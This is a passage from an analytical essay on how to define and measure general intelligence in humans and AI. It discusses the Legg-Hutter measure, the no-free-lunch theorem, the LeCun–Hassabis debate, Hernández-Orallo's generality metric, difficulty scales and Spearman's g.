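The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, which the theory represents as a "reference machine", an idealized computer that runs the programs. Translating a program from one language into another adds at most a fixed number of digits. Theorists can often ignore this addition, but it matters here because moving one environment from K = 1 to K = 3 was enough to reverse the ranking in the example.

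Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of language can change an agent's score. For any rule of behavior that a computer can follow, such as always guessing two heads, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule and gives no reward after the first departure from it. If the language gives this environment a short enough program, the environment dominates the sum, and an agent that follows the rule scores close to the highest possible score. The same technique can bring AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score in its own language, close to the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

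These languages are contrived, and the authors call one of their own constructions unnatural. Nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language would produce such absurd rankings. Still, the definition alone does not exclude the contrived languages, because there is no known satisfactory test for which languages are natural.

Leike and Hutter prove that, over all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. This comparison needs no weights, but it therefore can't show that one agent is more general than another. Suppose an agent has two buttons and the first one it presses fixes its total reward. In one environment, the left button earns 1 and the right button earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed, and the agent can't tell which environment it is in. An agent that presses left first does better in the first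 environment than one that presses right, but worse in the second. No agent can be sure of success in both, however much time or memory it has. Perfect competence at every computable task is therefore impossible for any agent, not only for humans.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

A similar difficulty affects learning from examples. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready proved for optimization in 1997, has a version for learners that a small example can illustrate. Three objects, A, B and C, are each labeled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labelings. A learner sees the correct labels for A and B and must predict the label of C. Suppose it always guesses that C has the same label as B.

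| Labels of A and B | Guess for C | Right if the labelling is | Wrong if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The learner is right for four of the eight labellings. Another learner might guess differently in some rows, but that would only swap the last two entries in those rows. If all eight labellings count equally, every learner is right about the unseen object half the time.

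Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, suggests that an AI system could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. This does not work in the example, because a system that picks its method after seeing A and B still makes one guess per row and still gets four out of eight.

The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats chance on average over all possible problems, weighted equally. If "general" means able to learn anything from limited data, nothing is general. But labellings are not equally likely in the real world. Suppose A, B and C are three consecutive winter days, and the label records whether a lake is frozen. If the lake's state stays the same from one day to the next 95 percent of the time, the learner in the table will be right about the third day 95 percent of the time, and a learner that always guesses the opposite will be right 5 percent of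 the time.

The successful learner assumes that neighboring cases are alike. That assumption helps with lakes, and also with a patient's temperature, the price of bread and neighboring points in a photograph. So a learner can depend on assumptions and still be competent in many domains. Yampolskiy quotes Chollet's point that the tasks relevant to our universe are not spread evenly over all conceivable problems. He also quotes physicists who argue that neural networks succeed partly because physics favors certain exceptionally simple patterns. The theorem doesn't settle how widely one set of assumptions will work, which is an empirical question.

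### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

LeCun and Hassabis argued over much the same points in December 2025. LeCun had already said in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that human intelligence is "quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore something of a misnomer. On a podcast, he used chess as evidence. The Decoder reports that he thinks people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to search through the possible sequences of moves and replies.

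Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the tasks it learns, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He argued that human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) both approximate a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

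The argument has the same weakness as Deutsch's claim about explanations, because being able to carry out a procedure is different from being able to find it. The learner with three objects could represent all eight labellings and still be unable to tell from the labels of A and B which one was correct. More data would identify the correct labelling only if it included the label of C, which would leave nothing to predict.

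A notion of generality that allows unlimited time is also of little use to an assessor, because players of very different skill count as equals under it. Given long enough, a patient beginner could work through every continuation of a chess game on paper and never make a mistake. By that standard she is as good as Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and both are as good as the best computer.

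Hassabis himself seems to require more of AGI than approximating a Turing machine. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos a month later, he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50 percent, though not through models built exactly like today's, and said that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. If the approximation were enough, the foundation models he had described in those terms would need no more breakthroughs.

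His better argument in the same exchange was that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence of what people have learned to do in the time available to them. It supports the claim that humans have a wide range of abilities, but not that they can be competent at every computable task.

LeCun's chess example is also weaker than it looks. It shows that even the best human players are far below a machine's level, but someone who does a thousand things at a modest level still has a wide range.

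### The reply from finite resources

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, develops LeCun's side of the argument. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and reply to Hassabis that even if it is, finite memory, time and attention restrict us to a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

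The sliver is tiny. A rule that gives a yes or no for every setting of 300 on-off switches has to cover about 10^90 settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical device could store the answers for an arbitrary rule of this kind. People can represent only a vanishing fraction of these rules, and the same is true of every computer that anyone will ever build. The reply therefore defeats the idealized claim that a real brain could learn anything computable, but it does not show that people are specialized compared with anything that could exist. Counting rules also treats them all as equally important, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, even though almost all of them have no pattern.

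LeCun has used a more telling example, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibers run from one eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them in infancy and inserted a device that shuffled the signals in a fixed but random way, all the information would still arrive. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the image. Nobody has done the experiment, so this is an informed guess. Unlike a patternless rule, the shuffled image could plausibly be mastered by another learner. A neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer, and assumes nothing about neighbors, can learn from shuffled images as easily as from ordinary ones, so the human weakness is specific to how our brains are built.

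### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they find that each of the well-known definitions of AGI fails at least one of these criteria. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. They also consider definitions based on human abilities, including Hassabis's and Chollet's, inconsistent because they equate generality with abilities that cover only some of the possible tasks. OpenAI's standard of economically valuable work is hard to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

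Some of these verdicts are too quick. Legg and Hutter offer a scale on which every agent gets some score, and the scale isn't infeasible just because nothing reaches the top. The charge of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "universal", but a general hospital isn't misnamed because there are illnesses it doesn't treat. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only semantics. They reply that the word matters when it names a field's goal, because researchers who believe people are general may aim only to imitate people. This is a sensible warning about research priorities, but it isn't evidence that human breadth is an illusion.

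Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They say this is close to Chollet's definition, except that they refuse to call it general or to tie progress to human benchmarks.

A system that met this description would be extraordinarily broad, which seems to conflict with their main theme, that specialists win and that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. One can reconcile the two by separating the learner from what it becomes. A young person might be able to train as either a surgeon or a concert pianist without having time for both, and one method of learning could likewise produce many specialists. So they recommend specialization in what a system does after adapting,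 while the range of things it could adapt to remains very wide.

The new definition also has trouble meeting the paper's own conditions. Speed of learning is measurable for one task, but comparing two systems requires a set of tasks and a decision about how much each counts. One system might learn languages in a day and take a year to learn plumbing, while another does the reverse. The word "useful" should help to choose the tasks, but the paper leaves it undefined and says that the debate about it belongs elsewhere. Without a definition of "useful", the new definition has the same gap as those it is supposed to replace.

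They support specialization partly by arguing that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. The arithmetic is right if the tasks have nothing in common, but effort spent on one task may also serve others. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can also hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Their example of success through concentration is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. As a counterexample, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* from If Anyone Builds It notes that a variant of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo also broke previous records at chess. Neither example settles how much shared structure and competition for capacity matter in general.

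### Definitions that make generality impossible or relative

Yampolskiy reaches LeCun's conclusion from a definition. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn, so humans are not general if some agent can learn even one task that no human can. His candidates include working out a person's face from a recording of her voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. Narrow AI systems already do such things. He doesn't report any attempt to train people to do them, but he suggests we could prove that a task is beyond us by estimating how fast a person can process the necessary information and showing that even 120 years would be too short.

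The argument is valid, but Yampolskiy's definition requires full generality. Under it, anything less counts as only human-level, and he concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. No possible agent could meet the definition if it is taken literally, because in some environments, like the one with two buttons, an agent can't recover from its first mistake. He avoids this problem by limiting the range to tasks that an agent can learn efficiently.

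Yampolskiy considers only people without computers, and the verdict on humans depends on that choice. People wrote the programs that recover passwords from typing sounds, so with computers they can do it. The same page of If Anyone Builds It points out that humans have flown faster than a falcon and dived deeper than a sperm whale in machines they designed. An assessor has a reason to exclude machines when measuring what a mind can learn unaided, but not when measuring what people can accomplish. Yampolskiy also allows a more modest notion of generality, describing dolphins, mice and humans as general over different, overlapping sets of domains.

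*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that statements about generality are incomplete until they specify the family of tasks, how often each task occurs, how performance is scored, and what resources the system may use. To count as AGI, a system must meet nine conditions defined relative to these choices. The breadth condition requires a set level of performance on all but a small share of the tasks. Others cover learning within a task, transfer, and whether the system's confidence matches its success.

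One of his theorems is that a system can satisfy the conditions for one mix of tasks and fail them for another. The proof compares a mix containing only a task the system does well with a mix containing only a task it does badly. The proof is correct, but nobody would call either mix broad. A chess program that plays well would pass the breadth condition on a "mix" containing only chess. The theorem shows that one must specify a mix, but not whether verdicts would vary much among mixes of many different tasks.

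Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality, which is more than he proves. Suppose the breadth condition tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks, and a system currently fails on none. The system no longer passes if a task it cannot do makes up 6 percent of the new mix, but it still passes if that task makes up only 1 percent. His theorem covers only changes larger than the tolerated share of failures. A very small change can make a system fail the condition only if the system was already at the limit.

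Majumdar's last main result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it satisfies the conditions. That would rule out a program that could certify any system, but an examiner usually has only one system to test. She can draw tasks from a stated mix and estimate how often the system fails, with the usual statistical uncertainty. Majumdar is right that she needs to state the mix. But he goes too far in calling predictions of AGI a category error, because a forecaster can avoid the error by saying which tasks she has in mind.

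### Imperfect generality

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that perfect generality is impossible but holds that some intelligences are still more general than others. He illustrates the limit with a hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of fixed length. Scrambling is quick, but if the function is secure, nobody has a practical way to recover the text. If someone picks a long random string, scrambles it, and writes a tiny program that stores the original, the program can immediately output the string that produced the scrambled one. A superintelligence the size of a galaxy could not do so unless it looked inside the program or tricked someone into revealing the answer.

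A small system can solve a problem that a vastly larger one cannot, and no mind solves everything. Yudkowsky objects to the next step, from "there is no perfectly general intelligence" to "there is nothing remarkable about how many more domains humans can learn than chimpanzees". One mind can be much more general than another even if no mind is perfectly general.

The tiny program is also a poor rival to the superintelligence. Its maker put the answer in, as with the stored conversations in Block's machine. Legg and Hutter's measure would give its success almost no weight, because an environment that rewards only this answer must contain the random string or its scrambled form, and so needs a long program to specify it. Lacking this kind of competence tells us very little about someone.

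Yudkowsky's point is a good reply to the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". Their examples of human limits show that people are not universal, which Hassabis did not need to deny. To show that human generality is not meaningful, they would have to show that people are no broader than other animals or than narrow machines. But Yudkowsky's point establishes only that such differences can be real. We would need evidence to know how large they are and what explains them.

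It is also hard to compare the generality of two systems when each can do something the other cannot. *If Anyone Builds It* admits that there is no mature formal theory of generality, but gives an example in which the comparison seems clear. Alice and Beth both move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth is better at getting everywhere else.

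An invented example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose 100 trips are possible in the town. Alice always succeeds on her three and fails on the other 97, while Beth succeeds 90 percent of the time on every trip. If all trips count equally, Alice scores 0.03 and Beth 0.9. Alice scores higher only if her three routes carry more than 90 percent of the total weight. She may have good reason to weight them that way if she never drives anywhere else. Beth ranks higher for nearly every other purpose, and an assessor can be confident of this without knowing the correct set of weights or believing that there is one. Using Leike and Hutter's contrived languages is like giving almost all the weight to Alice's routes.

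The ranking is robust, but the score behind it mixes how many trips a driver can make with how well she makes them. A third driver who always succeeds on half the trips and always fails on the rest would score 0.5, and so would a fourth who gets lost half the time on any trip.

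## Measuring generality separately from capability

The third and fourth drivers get the same score, although one is dependable on half the trips and the other on none. To learn more about them, we would need to know which trips they fail. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking how difficult the failed tasks were. Anything with limited resources will fail at some tasks, so failure is a sign of narrowness only when it occurs on easy tasks while harder ones are solved.

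*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) had already illustrated the idea with calculators. People consider an ordinary pocket calculator general at multiplication even though it can't handle numbers with too many digits. They would not consider a calculator general at multiplication if it could multiply only even numbers.

### From a curve to two numbers

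The assessor gives every task a difficulty, *h*, of zero or more. She then plots ψ(h), the share of tasks at difficulty *h* that the system solves, against *h*. Most curves start high and fall as the tasks get harder.

*Capability* is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, its capability is simply that difficulty.

The area doesn't show where the successes lie, so the next quantity weights each success by its difficulty:

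M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Of two curves with the same area, the one with more successes among the hard tasks has the larger M. M takes its smallest possible value, Ψ²/2, when the system solves all of the easiest tasks and none of the others. *Spread* measures the distance from that pattern, and generality is its reciprocal:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 ÷ S

Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder. Its capability is 4 and M is 8, so S = √(16 − 16) = 0. Generality is 1/S, so this agent's generality counts as unlimited. A second agent solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 8. Its capability is also 4, but M is 16, so S = √(32 − 16) = 4 and its generality is 0.25. A third agent solves everything up to difficulty 2 and half the tasks between 2 and 6. Its capability is also 4, but M is 10, so S = √(20 − 16) = 2 and its generality is 0.5.

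On these measures, capability can grow without any loss of generality. If engineers improved the second agent so that it solved everything up to 3 and half the tasks between 3 and 11, its capability would rise from 4 to 7 and its spread would still be 4. An agent with unlimited generality is also predictable, because once it has solved a task, we know that it can solve every easier one.

The measure does not always separate the two drivers, though. If the dependable driver succeeds on the easier half of the trips, she resembles the first agent. But if she succeeds on half the trips at every level of difficulty, she has the same curve as the driver who gets lost half the time on any trip. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, an earlier report on the measure, removes unreliability first by counting a task as accomplished only if the agent's expected rate of success reaches a threshold, such as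 70 percent. With that threshold, the dependable driver is credited with her half of the trips and the other driver with none.

### Why even scores are a poor substitute

Low variance in an agent's scores across domains can be a misleading sign of generality, though it might seem a simpler measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of two agents that take six tests of four questions each and both average 0.625. The first scores 0.5 on three tests and 0.75 on the other three, a variance of 0.016. The second gets three perfect scores, one 0.75 and two zeros, a variance of 0.203. By this measure, the first agent looks far more general.

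But the 24 questions also belong to four domains, which cut across the tests, and the first agent has failed every question in one of them. This doesn't show in its test scores because the failures are spread over several tests. The second agent did consistently well on the easy questions and failed the hard ones. So the result depended on how the questions were grouped, and grouping them by domain would have revealed the first agent's failures. Using variance also means treating 0.75 on one test as equivalent to 0.75 on another, which is rarely true. And a system that gets everything wrong, like one in Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's synthetic examples, is rewarded for failing uniformly because its variance is zero.

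Domains still matter despite this example. An assessor who knows that the first agent fails everything in one domain has learned something she could not infer from its capability or generality. But the difficulty curve can reveal a problem before anyone has guessed where the gap is.

### Comparing agents of different capability

Raw generality can mislead when agents differ in capability. An agent that solves every task between difficulties 7 and 8 but none of the easier ones is about as far from general as an agent can be. Yet with Ψ = 1 and M = 7.5, its spread is 3.74 and its generality is 0.27. That is slightly higher than the 0.25 of the agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 8, but only because the first agent has so few successes to spread out.

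For comparisons, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore use a normalised score. They set a maximum difficulty, *q*, and compare the agent's spread with what other agents of the same capability could have. An agent that is equally good at every difficulty up to *q* has S² = Ψ(q − Ψ), and one that solves only the hardest tasks has twice that. The normalised score is 1 for an agent that solves all the easiest tasks and no others, 0 for the equally good agent, and −1 for the one that solves only the hardest. Other agents get the square root of 1 − S²/[Ψ(q − Ψ)], or, if that quantity is negative, minus the square root of its size. (The published formula leaves out this handling of signs, but the stated range from −1 to 1 requires it.)

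When *q* is 8, the normalised score ranks the two agents sensibly, giving the half-solver 0 and the strange specialist −1. But the half-solver gets 0 only because the test stops at 8. If the assessor added tasks up to difficulty 16 and the agent failed all of them, its normalised generality would rise to 0.82 without any change in what it can do. The higher score makes some sense, because on the longer test the agent does do better at easier tasks. Still, comparing normalised scores from two tests requires checking the range of difficulty in each.

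### People, programs and monkeys

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to thirteen scenarios, partly to find out whether more capable individuals are also more general.

In one study, 496 people worked through 23 mazes, each a lattice with yellow dots. To succeed, a participant had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. The difficulty depended on features such as the size of the maze and the number of steps. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03, so how capable someone was at the mazes barely predicted how general she was at them. About 13 percent of participants did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some may have used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as always staying near the middle.

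This result needs some caution because 23 mazes are few for judging the shape of one person's curve. One careless slip on an easy maze can noticeably lower a participant's generality, and such random errors tend to pull correlations toward zero. The measure also works best when everybody succeeds on the easiest mazes and fails on the hardest, but this test had no trivial mazes (difficulties ran from about 9 to 19).

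In the second test, the task was to supply the missing letter in a series. The measure of difficulty was based on theory and combined the length of a program that produces the solution with the logarithm of the number of steps the program takes. Forty-eight people and twelve programs took the test. Among the people, capability and normalised generality had a correlation of 0.36, so those who could solve harder series also tended to be more general. With the programs included, the correlation was 0.32.

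Two of the programs, "repdiff" and "alternate", treated letters as numbers and looked for arithmetic progressions. They were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that followed such a progression and failed on easy ones that followed another pattern. MagicHaskeller, a system not designed for letter series, had middling capability and generality by human standards. The least capable programs gave the same letter every time. Most of these also had low generality, but the one that always answered "a" did better because "a" solved a few easy problems, which shows that a short test can make a system look general by accident.

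The third test used data on object recognition from humans, macaques and six kinds of artificial neural network. Subjects saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. Across the eight groups, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.92, which would suggest that the two can hardly vary independently, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the test's design may have produced this figure. The range of difficulty was small, and each group's results were aggregated, over 1,472 people for the humans and five monkeys for the macaques. Eight data points are also weak evidence for a general claim.

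A test of ten rats shows why it can be useful to measure generality separately from capability. The rats had to tell a new smell from smells they had already met, up to 72 of them. Researchers often score such tests by counting correct answers before the first mistake, which assumes that a rat's memory works perfectly until it is full. But most of the curves plotting success against the number of smells were nearly flat. A rat's capability was little help in predicting whether it would succeed with a given number of smells, which a single score for memory capacity would have concealed.

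### The shallow generalist

The measure also allows an agent to be general but not very capable. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 with one that solves everything up to difficulty 2. Both have unlimited generality, though the first is more capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether we can conceive of a generic assistant that can do only a wide range of simple things, and it seems that we can. It might add small numbers, name common animals, set a table and find its way to the next room, but fail at anything that took more than a few seconds' thought.

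Such an assistant is a counterexample to the idea that being more general always makes something more intelligent. It has a higher generality score than a person who makes occasional silly mistakes, but almost everyone would call the person more intelligent. The assistant does not refute the inseparability claim, because that claim is consistent with something being general without being intelligent.

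To refute the claim, we would need something intelligent that lacks generality. The nearest candidate in these experiments is a program such as repdiff, but a defender can say that, like Descartes' clock, it does one thing very well because someone built it to do that. The measure can't settle this, because capability is only the area under a curve of successes, and the dispute is about whether those successes show intelligence. The people who did worse on the easier mazes are not much better as counterexamples, because although nobody doubts that they are intelligent, they can do a great deal besides mazes.

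The measure makes it harder to state the claim that an intelligence must be general, because a defender of the claim has to decide how much generality to require. If she requires unlimited generality, no human qualifies, since everyone sometimes fails at a task that is easier than others they have solved. If she requires only a good score on some set of tasks, Deep Blue might qualify, because on a set of chess problems it would probably solve nearly all the easy ones and fail mostly at the hardest. If she requires a good score over a wide range of domains, she has to say which domains and justify the choice.

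The measure also does not show how a system succeeds. Hernández-Orallo accepts that a patchwork of separate solutions, with a switch to choose among them, can count as general, so Block's machine seems to qualify. But a calculation in the same report suggests that high scores are still some evidence against a system of this kind, because the storage it needs grows so quickly. Suppose the difficulty of a task is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that solves it, and a system stores a separate solution for each task. Covering every task up to difficulty 10 takes about 18,000 digits of storage. Covering every task up to difficulty 100 takes about 10^32, far more than all the world's computers could hold.

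The calculation assumes that the solutions have nothing in common, although real tasks share a lot. Even so, it shows how generality can serve as evidence. A small table of stored answers could explain a shallow generalist's successes, and a large one could explain a specialist's. But storage alone becomes an implausible explanation when a system is both very capable and very general over a wide range of tasks. This supports the suspicion about prepared answers that motivates the inseparability claim. It doesn't settle whether a narrower system might also work its answers out.

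### Evaluating generality and dropping intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, draw the more radical conclusion that researchers should evaluate language models for generality and stop asking how intelligent they are. They argue that intelligence has no stable definition. They also find that models with higher scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle test, do not always score higher on LMArena, which reflects people's preferences. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, since the answer people prefer may not be the most intelligent one.

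In their view, evaluations of intelligence rest on three assumptions: that a system should do well across many tasks (*generality*), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (*stability*), and that intelligence is a real property underlying a system's performance (*realism*). They want to keep only generality.

To show that generality doesn't depend on stability or realism, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer aims for good average performance over all three sports, and her robot learns something that transfers among them. The stability engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so his robot fails at polo. The realism engineer assumes that a list of numbers, called "athletic intelligence", determines performance at each sport. Dhar and colleagues argue that this robot fails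 because no finite list can capture the incompatible demands of the three sports.

The story is less convincing than it seems. The generality engineer succeeds partly because she knows about polo in advance, and her robot might also fail at a fourth sport. Her robot also learns a shared representation, close to what the realist was looking for. The realist's failure does not follow from the definitions. Each sport has its own rule for turning the list into a performance, so a list of three numbers, one for each sport, would be enough. That list would hardly deserve the name "athletic intelligence", but it shows that the formal version of realism rules out almost nothing.

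Dhar and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on the engineers, because we can record how widely a system succeeds without supposing that a single hidden property explains its success. They expect the objection that intelligence is real, and reply that overlap among tasks might explain why good performances go together. If so, an evaluator doesn't need to assume a hidden property. This gives her good reason to stay neutral about realism about intelligence, but not to reject it.

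A greater difficulty is that they use "generality" for two different quantities. They first define it as average performance over the tasks a system might face. Then they argue, correctly, that an average is not enough, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only on the hardest. So they adopt the difficulty curve and define generality as 1 ÷ S. They present this as following the 2021 measure, but their formula for spread is different:

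S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. This formula measures how far the successes lie from their own average, whereas the original measures how far they are from filling the easy end of the scale. For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4, h̄ is 2 and S² is 4³ ÷ 12, or 5.33. S is therefore 2.31, and generality is 0.43 rather than unlimited. The two formulas compare as follows.

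| What the agent solves | Original generality | Generality under the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 2 | unlimited | 1.22 |
| Everything up to 4 | unlimited | 0.43 |
| Everything up to 8 | unlimited | 0.15 |
| Half the tasks at each difficulty up to 8 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Only the tasks between 7 and 8 | 0.27 | 3.46 |

Under the new formula, an agent becomes less general by learning to solve harder tasks, even if it forgets nothing. The agent that solves everything up to difficulty 8 scores below the one that solves only half of those tasks. The specialist that fails every easy task scores highest. This cannot be what Dhar and colleagues intended, since they describe a general system as one that succeeds at the easier tasks before a clean decline.

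Restoring the original formula would remove these results, but the proposal to evaluate generality alone would still fail. The first three agents would tie, so someone choosing a model would need to know their capability as well to prefer the one that solves everything up to 8 over the one that stops at 2. Average performance would favor the better agent, but it has the flaw that Dhar and colleagues themselves identified.

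### Whose tasks, and difficult for whom?

Both numbers also depend on which tasks the assessor includes. Hernández-Orallo observes that developers can specialize AI systems for IQ tests, so that a system is general within the test but highly specialized with respect to everything outside it. A longer test of the same kind won't reveal this. Dhar and colleagues make a related mistake when they claim that the error in estimating a model's average performance shrinks with the total number of questions. An earlier step in their proof includes a separate source of estimation error that depends only on the number of tasks. With a million questions about each of four tasks, we could measure almost exactly how well a model does those four, but we would learn very little about how well it does a fifth.

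The difficulty scale matters even when the tasks stay the same. An agent with a perfect cut-off keeps its unlimited generality however we stretch or squeeze the scale, but the ranking of other agents can change. Suppose one agent solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 4, and another solves everything up to 4 and half the tasks between 4 and 9. Their spreads are 2 and 2.5, so the first is more general. If we replace every difficulty by its square root, the tasks stay in the same order, but the first agent now solves half the tasks up to 2, and the second solves everything up to 2 and half the tasks between 2 and 3. Their spreads become 1 and 0.5, so the second is more general. To choose between the scales, we need a reason to think that equal distances on one of them represent equal additions of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo prefers scales with that property, such as those that count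 the resources a solution requires, but no such scale is available for many tasks.

Two reasonable measures of difficulty may rank the same tasks differently. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. On one scale, a flower was difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. On the other, it was difficult if a decision tree needed many questions to classify it. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was −0.32 on the first scale and 0.11 on the second. Switching scales also changed which program was most capable and which was most general. Since the choice of scale matters this much for 150 flowers, a single difficulty scale for chess, conversation and plumbing seems a long way off.

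Assessors can do without a theory of difficulty if they call a task difficult when most test-takers fail it, but the rating then depends on who takes the test. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six test sets from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each. They compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for humans, such as the school grade a question was written for, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for the models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. Most of these signs are indirect, and a comparison with how often people get each question wrong might show closer agreement. Still, a model that seems to fail at random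 on a scale built from school grades may have a success rate that falls steadily with difficulty on a scale built from other models' results. Calling it less general than a person would then partly reflect the choice of a human scale.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) replaces the single scale with eighteen. Each measures one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding what other people believe, and written descriptions with examples define its levels from 0 to "5 or above". A story about a child who looks for her marble in the wrong place, because she did not see another child move it, may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. One of the scales measures volume. Ten easy additions are harder to get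 entirely right than one, but they require no better arithmetic, and a single scale of difficulty would mix the amount of work with the skill it requires.

A language model assigned levels to 16,108 questions, and the team used these levels to draw eighteen curves for each of the fifteen models it evaluated. Each curve gives a model's ability on one scale, so the result is a profile with no overall number for generality. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we can predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low. People wrote the descriptions of the levels, so the levels could have the same human bias as school grades. But predictions based on them were more accurate than predictions from several methods that didn't use them, especially for unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the scales capture a good deal of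 what makes tasks difficult for language models.

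## Whether competence in one domain predicts competence in others

Drawing up a profile of abilities takes many tests, and an assessor often has the result of only one. She may know that a job applicant is good at algebra, or that a new language model has solved hard mathematics problems, and want to predict how well the applicant or model will do in other domains. Psychologists have studied this question in people for more than a century, and other researchers now apply the same statistical methods to language models.

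### Spearman's general factor

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' school performance with their ability to tell apart similar sounds, lights and weights. Pupils who did well at one thing tended to do well at others. For example, marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 means one mark perfectly predicts the other.

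Spearman treated a mark in any subject as the sum of a general ability that helps with every subject, an ability specific to that subject, and chance. The specific abilities are unrelated, so any correlation between two subjects must come from the general one. He thought of this general ability as a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*.

The theory predicts that if the general factor correlates with French at 0.9 and with mathematics at 0.8, French and mathematics will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It also predicts that among pupils with equal general ability, those who are better at French will be no better at mathematics. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, reports that Spearman's data fitted the theory but that larger and more varied data did not, because some tests still correlated after researchers had allowed for the general factor. Many psychologists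 now put *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as abstract reasoning below it and narrow ones at the bottom.

To extract a general factor, a statistician puts all the scores on a common scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation among people as possible. If four tests each correlate at 0.5 with the other three, they all get the same weight. If each score has a variance of 1, the sum of the four has a variance of 4 + (12 × 0.5) = 10. Dividing by 4, to correct for having added four scores, gives 2.5. The total variance of the four scores is 4, so the factor accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5 percent of it. The same calculation gives 25 percent for four uncorrelated tests, so a factor can account for a quarter of the variance even when the tests share nothing. This method is principal component analysis. Factor analysis in the strict sense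 sets aside the variation peculiar to each test and usually gives lower figures. For human test scores, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40 to 60 percent, while Shalizi thinks about a third is more usual.

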